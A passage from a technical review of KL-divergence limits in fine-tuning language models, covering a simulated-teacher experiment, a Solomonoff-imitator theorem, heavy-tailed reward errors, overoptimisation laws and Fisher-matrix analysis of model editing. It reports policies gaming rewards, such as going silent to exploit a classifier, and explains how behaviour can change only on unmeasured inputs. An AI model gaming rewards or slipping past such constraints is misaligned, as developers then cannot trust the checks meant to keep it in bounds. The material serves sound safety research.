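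With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use so few tokens that many fit into one episode. Most of the KL came from the first few turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts another one, so staying silent added almost no KL. The 20-nat policy also changed the transcript from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns and again used KL only once. Ten nats were not enough to change the spacing or make silence certain, but the 10-nat policy still used nearly all of its budget to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

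GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose the policy named first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against base model | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat policy against base model | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

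The researchers also retrained the policies on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budget, which halves the average KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, because more of the episode came after the policy switched to silence. At 20 nats, the policy behaved less like the base model even though its per-token KL had fallen. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL.

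The experiment is good evidence of what a policy does with its KL budget when optimisation succeeds, but weaker evidence of how often it succeeds. The team did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10 nats, then discarded one of the 10-nat runs as "insufficiently optimized" because its policy earned much less reward than the others. A developer estimating how often a 10-nat limit prevents a bad policy would count that run. The reward was also easy to exploit, and the harm was mild, since a teacher who ignores the student would probably seem condescending. On the other hand, this was not a strong optimiser, because it trained only a single layer on top of Mixtral's activations.

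### Close to the model, far from the people it imitates

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if it originally had a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy is more than 10 nats from the people whose writing Mixtral learned to predict, even though it is within 10 nats of Mixtral itself.

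This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points close to a third are also close to each other. Suppose people never give a certain harmful answer, and a model trained on their writing gives it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence of the people from the model is $-\ln 0.995$, or 0.005 nats. Pretraining minimises a divergence in this direction, so it can easily leave such an error. A policy identical to the model has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the people, because it sometimes gives the harmful answer.

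The paper's main theorem shows that even an extremely careful imitator would have this weakness. The imitator in the theorem is Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. It considers every program that could be producing the data, which here are the actions of trusted people. Each program starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts those actions.

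Take any program that has predicted these people well. Now write a longer one that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens for the first time, and from then on pursues a high reward. The extra instructions take at most

$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d \ \text{ bits}.$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, here the event $E$, the reward function $U$, and a number $u$ that sets how much reward to aim for. The constant $d$ covers the remaining code. So the longer program starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. As long as $E$ has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, so the data cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.

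Every program in the mixture has a reward-seeking counterpart, so the counterparts together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. Write $\xi$ for the imitator and $\pi^*$ for the reward-seeking policy. The logarithm of their ratio can't exceed $\Delta \ln 2$, so

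$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi) \le \Delta \ln 2 \ \text{ nats}.$$

If the extra instructions took 30 bits, switching to reward-seeking would use at most 21 nats of the KL budget, however long the policy sought reward afterwards. A policy can also copy the imitator until $E$ happens, and copying uses none of the budget.

More data from trusted people hardly raises this figure. It can do so only by including simple events that had not happened before, so that the simplest unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of this event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Simple new events keep occurring just because time passes. For example, reaching step one billion is unprecedented when it happens, and it takes few bits to describe.

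How much this matters for real models is uncertain. The paper concedes that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm. Nobody can compute $K$, so the bound doesn't give a number of nats for Mixtral or any other network. A real network might also assign far less probability than $2^{-\Delta}$ to a person suddenly becoming a reward-seeker. The theorem proves only that a suitable policy exists, not that RL will find it. The teacher experiment supports part of the argument, since RL did find a simple behaviour, silence, that people wouldn't show and that the base model readily continued. It doesn't support the claim that near-optimal behaviour is generally simple, because silence would have been simple whether or not it earned a high reward.

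Some other measures of distance, such as total variation, would work less well than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, the policy with the highest expected reward adds probability only to reward-maximising actions, even if the base policy behaves exactly as the trusted people do. A finite KL budget at least prevents any action to which the base model gives zero probability.

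Cohen and colleagues propose to change the base model instead. Their imitator keeps a set of programs that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible programs give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the set contains the program that truly describes the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. Any policy within $b$ nats of the imitator is then also within $b$ nats of the people, a guarantee that an ordinary imitator lacks.

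The requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. But no one knows how to compute this imitator or approximate it well, so the paper has no experiments with it. An ensemble of models might be a start, though the researchers are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophic outcomes are possible. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

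### Rare errors with huge rewards

In the teacher experiment the policy misbehaved for most of an episode, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a policy that behaves normally almost all the time and still earns an enormous proxy reward. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an output and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$. They prove that if the base model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

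Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ for every $t \ge 1$, which gives it a mean of 2. Under the base model, an error above 10,000 has probability $10^{-8}$. Let the policy raise this to $10^{-3}$, scaling up all such outputs equally and scaling down the rest. By the event-cost formula, the KL is

$$10^{-3}\ln\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-8}} + 0.999\,\ln\frac{0.999}{1-10^{-8}} \approx 0.0115 - 0.0010 = 0.0105 \ \text{nats}.$$

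Errors above 10,000 average 20,000 in this distribution, so the mean rises from 2 to about 22. Going further into the tail raises the mean more with less divergence. If the policy raises the probability of an error above one million from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$, the mean rises to about 202 with a KL of only 0.0017 nats, which is ten times the gain for a sixth of the divergence.

The policy's true value $V$ barely changes. At least 999 in 1,000 replies are drawn just as before, and if $V$ is light-tailed, the change in its average goes to zero as the KL does. Kwa and colleagues call a huge proxy reward with no real improvement over the base model "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. But if the harm from bad outputs were itself heavy-tailed, then by the same arithmetic a tiny KL could permit a large expected loss.

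Light tails rule the construction out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short derivation for a normally distributed reward $r$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a policy with a KL of $K$ and any $t>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mu \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{t(r-\mu)}\big] \;=\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

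The right side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. When $K$ is 0.0105 nats, no policy can raise the average reward by more than 0.145 standard deviations. With a heavy-tailed reward, the expectation of $e^{tr}$ is infinite for every positive $t$, so the inequality sets no limit.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They checked the tails of the scores from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

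Random samples give little information about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these in 1% of its replies would have a KL of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, a very poor use of the budget. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both reward models are small and old. A light-tailed total score also suggests, but does not prove, that the error within it is light-tailed.

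Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training must end this way. Many other policies also score well, and the researchers think it more likely that reward and KL both keep growing under an ordinary penalty. They worry more about a cap on KL or a controller that holds it at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once rare errors supply most of the reward, making them more extreme can increase reward more than improving ordinary replies. Bounding the reward removes this problem but can create another. If a developer clips the profits that a stock-trading agent receives as reward, the agent has no reason to take its largest gains and losses into account.

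Another remedy is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

which for $\alpha>1$ puts more weight on outcomes that have become many times more likely. In the example above, errors over 10,000 became 100,000 times more likely. At $\alpha=2$ the divergence of that policy is 4.6 nats, compared with 0.0105 for KL. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit bounds the proxy reward for many heavy-tailed distributions, namely those whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/c)^\theta}$ for some positive $c$ and $\theta$. A power law such as $1/t^2$ falls more slowly than that, so their guarantee doesn't cover it. In their experiments, Rényi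 penalties of higher order reduced the inflation of extreme rewards, and the proxy agreed better with a stronger "gold" reward than it did under KL. They produced the extreme rewards deliberately, by making the rewards heavy-tailed or by attacking them at the level of tokens. That tests the remedy, but it is no evidence that ordinary reward models need it.

### Does the penalty improve true reward?

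Optimisation can reduce true quality even when a reward model looks light-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

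They used two kinds of optimisation. One was RL, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ has a conventional KL value of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 1,000 answers corresponds to 5.9 nats and choosing from 60,000 to 10. Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the curves that fitted were

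$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and so could withstand more optimisation. The researchers settled on the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

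Kwa and colleagues think these declines happened because error and true quality are not independent in practice. Optimising for features that a reward model overrates may also produce features that people dislike. In one of their examples where the two are dependent, the errors average zero at every level of true quality but are large only for mediocre answers. Selecting for ever higher scores then mostly picks mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and true quality stops improving even though every tail is light.

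Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in RL. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have overestimated the benefit. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warned that this finding could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one reward model size.

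KL was also a poor way to compare methods. RL used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, since a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward.

The same rise and fall occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

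Later work complicates the early-stopping result. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with KL regularisation than without it. This is also consistent with the early-stopping result, because the regularised policy stayed close to its starting point, while the unregularised one reached a high KL and performed poorly. But when the reward model was designed not to overestimate unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the KL term. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a KL limit can reduce the damage from a flawed reward, but the policy still maximises that same reward within a smaller region.

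*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives evidence that true reward also depends on how training reaches a policy. Some developers periodically reset the reference model to the current policy. If each round finds the policy that maximises the penalised reward, $k$ rounds give the same result as training once with a penalty of $\beta/k$, because the factors of $\exp(r/\beta)$ multiply. In the experiments, the proxy rewards matched, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. A developer therefore can't infer the true reward from the proxy reward and the effective strength of the penalty.

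How large a budget can a reward model support? Aouad and colleagues studied how the answer depends on the number of preference comparisons, $M$, used to train it. In their theoretical model, the possible gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond roughly $\ln(pM)$ nats, more divergence brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

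They tested the dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew about as slowly as predicted. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form remains uncertain. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy. Since RL uses KL much less efficiently than best-of-$n$, the budget at which a trained policy peaks could be quite different.

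A well-chosen KL penalty can sometimes stop reward hacking (earning reward through a shortcut the developer didn't intend) without preventing useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty to preserve a reference persona, the character a model shows under a particular system prompt. In their RL runs, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every system prompt they tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains from RL.

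## Why do many parameters leave room for change outside the measured data?

A KL constraint limits how far outputs can change on the prompts that a developer measures. But fine-tuning changes parameters, and each parameter affects the outputs on many prompts, so keeping the outputs fixed on some prompts could keep them nearly fixed on the rest. Whether it does depends on which parameter changes preserve the measured outputs and how those changes affect the outputs on other prompts.

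### A model with two parameters

A logistic model answers "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where the logit $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the model has two inputs and two parameters, $z = a x_1 + b x_2$, and the base model has $a = b = 0$. The base model then answers "yes" half the time on every input.

Suppose a developer measures KL only at the input $(1,0)$. The logit there is just $a$, so raising $b$ from 0 to 5 gives a measured KL of zero. At $(1,1)$, the same change moves the probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.993. The KL at that input is 0.65 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for this base model.

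If the developer measures $(1,0.1)$ instead, raising $b$ by 5 adds 0.5 to the measured logit and gives a KL of 0.03 nats. Lowering $a$ by 0.5 cancels the added 0.5, so the measured KL is zero again, but the probability at $(1,1)$ is still 0.989. Keeping the KL at zero on this one input fixes $a + 0.1b$ and leaves other combinations of the parameters free.

Measuring both inputs fixes both parameters, because any change to $a$ or $b$ now alters at least one measured output. But the two inputs are so similar that they constrain $b$ only weakly. With $a=-0.24$ and $b=5$, the KL averaged over the two inputs is 0.0078 nats, while the probability at $(1,1)$ is 0.992. So even a KL limit of 0.01 nats does little to restrict the output at $(1,1)$.

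### The KL of a small parameter change

The same thing can happen with billions of parameters. Write $\theta_0$ for the base model's parameters and $d$ for a small change to them. The measured KL is zero at $d=0$ and can't be negative anywhere, so it has no linear term there. The first term that matters is quadratic:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big] \approx \tfrac12\, d^\top F d, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g\,g^\top\big],$$

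where $g$ is the gradient of $\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ with respect to the parameters at $\theta_0$. The matrix $F$ is the Fisher matrix on the measured distribution. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, derive this expansion for forward KL, and reverse KL has the same second-order term. In the logistic model, $F$ is the average of $p(1-p)\,xx^\top$, where $p$ is the base probability of "yes". For the input $(1,0.1)$ and a rise of 5 in $b$, the formula gives 0.031 nats, against a true value of 0.030.

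The eigenvectors of $F$ are perpendicular directions in parameter space, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda \ge 0$. A change of length $s$ along one of them has a measured KL of about $\lambda s^2/2$. If the eigenvalue is zero, the change has no effect on the measured KL to second order. If it is positive, a KL limit of $\varepsilon$ allows a change of length about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda}$, so an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller allows a change 100 times longer. The rank of $F$ is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. It can't exceed the number of parameters or the number of independent ways the measured outputs can vary.

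A free direction matters only if it changes the outputs on other prompts. Let $G$ be the Fisher matrix on some other set of prompts. To second order, the largest KL on those prompts for each nat of measured KL is

$$\max_d \frac{d^\top G\,d}{d^\top F\,d},$$

which is the largest $\lambda$ that solves $Gv=\lambda Fv$ for some nonzero $v$. This number is the top generalised eigenvalue of $G$ against $F$. For a developer who measures $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$ equally, it is 362 for the input $(1,1)$. A measured KL of 0.0001 nats is then compatible with about 0.036 nats there.

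If the ratio is finite, dividing the budget by 100 divides the worst case on the other prompts by 100, at least while changes stay small. But if $F$ is zero along some direction and $G$ is not, as when the developer measures only $(1,0)$ in the logistic model, the ratio has no upper limit and a tighter budget doesn't reduce the worst case.

### Does a larger sample use up the freedom?

One way to estimate how much freedom remains is to compare the number of probabilities that must stay fixed with the number of parameters. Suppose a developer measures KL on 30 replies of 2,000 tokens each, or 60,000 token positions, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Matching the base model exactly would mean holding 6 billion probabilities fixed, nearly one for each parameter in a 7-billion-parameter model. With 500 such replies, or a million positions, there would be 100 billion probabilities.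 By this count, a fairly small sample seems to leave no freedom.

That count greatly overstates the constraints, because the probabilities can't vary independently. At each position, a language model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector by a read-out matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) writes the Fisher matrix with respect to this hidden vector as the covariance of the read-out rows, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the hidden vector has 4,096 entries, this covariance has a rank of at most 4,096, however large the vocabulary is.

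With a fixed read-out matrix, 60,000 positions therefore impose at most about 250 million independent constraints. If fine-tuning also changes the read-out matrix, its 410 million entries can add at most 410 million more, for a total of about 660 million. A million positions impose at most 4.5 billion constraints with the read-out matrix included, so a 7-billion-parameter model must still have exact free directions (to second order). This argument guarantees some free directions up to about 1.6 million positions. Beyond that, they may or may not exist.

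But the count also overstates how much of the freedom can change the model's behaviour. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes the parameters but not the network's output on any prompt, so this direction is free for $F$ and for every possible $G$. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) attributes many near-zero eigenvalues to approximate symmetries of this kind. To the extent that this is right, a model can have a huge number of free directions and still have very little room for its behaviour to change.

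The larger problem with counting is that a KL budget is a single inequality on an average, so the policy doesn't have to match any particular probability. The number of nonzero eigenvalues therefore matters less than the effective rank, which is the number of directions in which a change of realistic size would exceed the budget. For a change of length $s$ and a budget of $\varepsilon$, these are the directions with eigenvalue $\lambda > 2\varepsilon/s^2$. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, the twenty-first is about a millionth of the first, and a change in its direction can be about a thousand times longer for the same KL. The budget can therefore constrain the model very little even when the matrix has full rank.

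### How fast do the eigenvalues fall?

Most measurements in neural networks are of a related matrix, the Hessian of the training loss, which contains the loss's second derivatives with respect to the parameters. It equals the Fisher matrix when the network fits its training data perfectly. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, 2016) found that most eigenvalues were near zero and a few were large. In larger networks, the large eigenvalues stayed the same and the rest were concentrated more tightly at zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun and Evci, 2017) found that changing the data, for instance by making the classes harder to separate, affected only the large eigenvalues. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians* (2019) reports that small classifiers had about as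 many large eigenvalues as classes.

This supports the idea that extra parameters mostly add free directions. But a language model chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens rather than ten classes, so it could have far more large eigenvalues than these networks.

*Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) estimates the Fisher matrix for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With 1,500 images and ten classes, the estimate can have at most 15,000 nonzero eigenvalues, but the distribution of eigenvalues stabilised as the number of images grew. The paper also reports that training reached zero loss even with randomised labels. Random labels have no pattern, so the network must have had enough capacity to set its output on each image almost independently of the others. This is evidence about full training, and it is harder to say whether a short fine-tuning run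 could make such selective changes to a pretrained model.

There is less evidence for large language models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the spectrum of the loss Hessian for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model on Wikipedia text and finds some very large negative eigenvalues. A Fisher matrix can't have negative eigenvalues, so the loss Hessian is a poor substitute for it with this model and text.

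Yang and colleagues estimated only the Fisher matrix's diagonal, which has one entry per parameter, for some of the weights in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the first layer they edited, the largest 1% of entries made up 17% of the total in Llama 3, 30% in Olmo 3 and 53% in Qwen2.5. Sensitivity is therefore very uneven, though in two of the three models most of the total lies outside the top 1%. The diagonal can also fail to show combinations of parameter changes that leave the measured outputs the same. If a developer measures only $(1,1)$ in the logistic model, both diagonal entries are 0.25, yet raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount doesn't change the output at that point.

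### Editing facts along free directions

Model editing tests in practice whether free directions are useful. An editing method changes specific facts in a trained model, such as who holds an office, and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Several methods do this by restricting the change to directions that have little effect on a reference sample.

The best-known method of this kind is *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which edits weight matrices in the middle of the network. Each reference text supplies one input vector to such a matrix, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix $K_0$. If a change $\Delta$ to the weights satisfies $\Delta K_0 = 0$, the layer's output on the reference texts stays exactly the same, however large $\Delta$ is. The set of changes with this property is called the null space. AlphaEdit finds it from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia,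 projects each edit into it, and penalises large edits.

After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 94.2% of paraphrases. An earlier method, MEMIT, which penalises changes on the reference sample instead of projecting them out, achieved 65.7% and 64.7%. On facts about related subjects that the edits should not have touched, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edited one in 89.5% of cases before editing and 67.9% afterwards. So edits that should have had no effect on the reference sample changed which answer the model favoured for many closely related facts.

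The guarantee also fails on the reference sample itself. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, note that $K_0$ usually has full rank. A layer's inputs have far fewer than 100,000 entries, so 100,000 samples typically span every direction, and only a zero change leaves all the reference outputs intact. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues of $K_0K_0^\top$ below a small threshold as zero. Each edit then disturbs the reference outputs slightly, and in *BetaEdit*'s tests the disturbance grew over 2,000 edits, often beyond that of MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original scores for edited facts, paraphrases and related facts, and found that performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits but degraded after about 5,000. Large-scale editing also harmed general task performance and changed when models refused requests.

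Yang and colleagues found that only a few dozen directions in Llama 3 exceeded AlphaEdit's threshold, so the projection left almost every edit nearly unchanged. Turning it off made little difference to the scores. Weakening the penalty on large edits made performance collapse, which suggests that most of AlphaEdit's success came from keeping the edits small. When the team lowered the threshold to remove more directions, the model retained related facts better but the edits worked less well, because some of the directions that mattered for the reference sample were also needed for the edits.

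Their own method keeps every direction and penalises each weight's change in proportion to its diagonal Fisher entry. In Llama 3 it preserved 75.7% of related facts, compared with 72.2% for a uniform penalty. Each figure comes from a single run, and the method averaged 73.9% over three further runs with different random seeds, so the true gap may be smaller.

Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *CrispEdit* that low-eigenvalue directions leave room for change. They argue that AlphaEdit's condition is stricter than necessary, because a layer's output can change without affecting the final prediction. CrispEdit therefore uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals the Fisher matrix for a language model trained in the usual way. This matrix would have $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries for a model with 7 billion parameters, so the method approximates it with two much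 smaller matrices per layer. It then finds the high-eigenvalue directions that account for a chosen share of the eigenvalue total and removes them from every gradient step of ordinary fine-tuning.

The table shows results, in percentages, for 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, with Wikipedia text as the reference sample. The edited model wrote out its answers, and another model judged them. This is harder than comparing the probabilities of two given answers, which is why AlphaEdit's scores are lower than before. MMLU tests general knowledge, IFEval tests instruction-following, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

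| Method | Edits correct, in a question-and-answer context | Edits correct, no context | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1 | 2.9 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Fine-tuning without projection | 46.8 | 9.9 | 69.3 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit scored only 38.4% and 28.4% without context on two other sets of facts, but it still changed thousands of answers while broad abilities stayed almost the same. A reference sample of 100 texts was enough for this, and by the earlier count, a sample of that size leaves billions of exact free directions. Base abilities held up reasonably well even when the method protected only the directions that made up half the eigenvalue total.

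The results are also evidence against the view that a model can drift anywhere outside the measured data. The reference sample was Wikipedia text, yet performance on mathematics and instruction-following held up. Either the directions that mattered for Wikipedia overlapped a good deal with those that mattered for the benchmarks, or the edits didn't tend to move the model along the other directions. These experiments can't separate the two explanations, because no one tried to damage mathematics while keeping Wikipedia text intact. A reward that favoured such damage would be a much stronger test of the remaining freedom to change than a list of new facts.

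### Changing behaviour only on some inputs

In the logistic model a change to $b$ affects every input in proportion to $x_2$, so measuring an input with even a small $x_2$ detects it. A nonlinear network can escape this limit. Add one ReLU unit to the model:

$$z = a x_1 + b x_2 + c\,\max(0,\ x_2 - 0.5).$$

The new term is zero at both $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, so the outputs at these two inputs don't depend on $c$. With the other parameters at zero, the measured KL is exactly zero for any $c$, but at $c = 10$ the probability at $(1,1)$ is 0.993. To detect this change, the developer would have to measure an input with $x_2$ above 0.5.

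Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, contain a great many units that work in a similar way. In each layer, part of the computation is a feed-forward block that takes the hidden vector $h$ and adds

$$\sum_i \sigma(h\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

to it. The key vector $k_i$ determines which inputs activate unit $i$, and the value vector $v_i$ determines what the unit adds when it is active. The function $\sigma$ is zero or close to zero for strongly negative inputs. If a unit is inactive throughout the measured text, fine-tuning can change its value vector with almost no measured KL. The change then appears only on inputs that activate the unit, which might be a language, a topic or a style of request that the measured text lacks.

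Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found value vectors in GPT-2 medium that promote toxic words. They then trained the model to avoid toxic text with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The training hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Instead, it made small shifts across many layers, which moved the hidden vectors away from the regions that activated the toxic value vectors. The model could still produce toxic text, and the researchers could easily restore the behaviour. This shows that training can change when a stored behaviour appears while leaving the behaviour itself in the weights.

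Conditional units make large selective changes possible, but training doesn't necessarily produce them. If the measured prompts never activate a unit, gradients computed only on those prompts are zero for the unit's weights and so don't change them. The change has to come from other training data or as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network. Researchers have trained language models to behave differently on rare inputs and normally on the rest, so selective changes are achievable in practice.

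### Where the second-order formula fails

The Fisher matrix describes small changes, and fine-tuning can make larger ones. For the logistic model measured at $(1,0)$ and $(1,0.1)$, with $a=-0.24$ and $b=5$, the quadratic formula predicts a KL of 2.8 nats at $(1,1)$. The true value is 0.64, and no policy could exceed 0.69. For a change of this size, the ratio of KL at $(1,1)$ to measured KL is about 83, rather than the 362 that the formula gives. The formula overstates the change here because the probability is already close to 1.

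The Fisher matrix can also be zero even when a larger parameter change would alter the output. For example, suppose a model has logit $abx$, with $a=b=0$. Changing either parameter alone doesn't affect the logit, so both directions appear unconstrained and the Fisher matrix is zero. But changing both to 2 gives a logit of 4 at $x=1$ and a KL of 0.60 nats. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with few trainable parameters, has a similar structure. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and starts one of them at zero, so the other has no effect until the first one changes.

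How quickly the free directions change depends on the network. In a model whose logits are linear in the parameters, such as the original logistic model, a direction with no effect on the measured logits stays free at any distance. Very wide networks approach this case. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the Hessian stays constant throughout training in the limit of infinite width. In real networks the free directions do change, so when Ikram and colleagues taught a small classifier of handwritten digits to recognise clothing, they recomputed the protected directions whenever the parameters had changed by more than 25%.

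The Fisher estimate may need less correction when updates are smaller. Yang and colleagues compared the Fisher diagonals of Llama 3 before and after 1,000 edits. The rankings of the weights correlated at 0.86 to 0.90, and between 61% and 71% of the top 1% of entries stayed in the top 1%. Updating the estimate after every batch of edits didn't improve the results. But these edits changed only five matrices, under a penalty designed to keep the changes small, so they don't show how accurate the estimate would stay over a long RL run.

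A developer can avoid the approximation on the measured prompts by computing the actual KL after training, as is normal with KL constraints. This corrects the error in $F$, but $G$ still gives only a local estimate of the KL on other prompts.

### Parameter count and update size

Training only a few parameters can change a model's behaviour substantially. Lee and colleagues also subtracted a single fixed vector of 1,024 numbers from GPT-2 medium's final hidden vector at every position. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. DPO, which could adjust every parameter, reduced it to 0.208. So even a tiny adapter, a small set of new parameters trained while the original ones stay frozen, can have broad effects.

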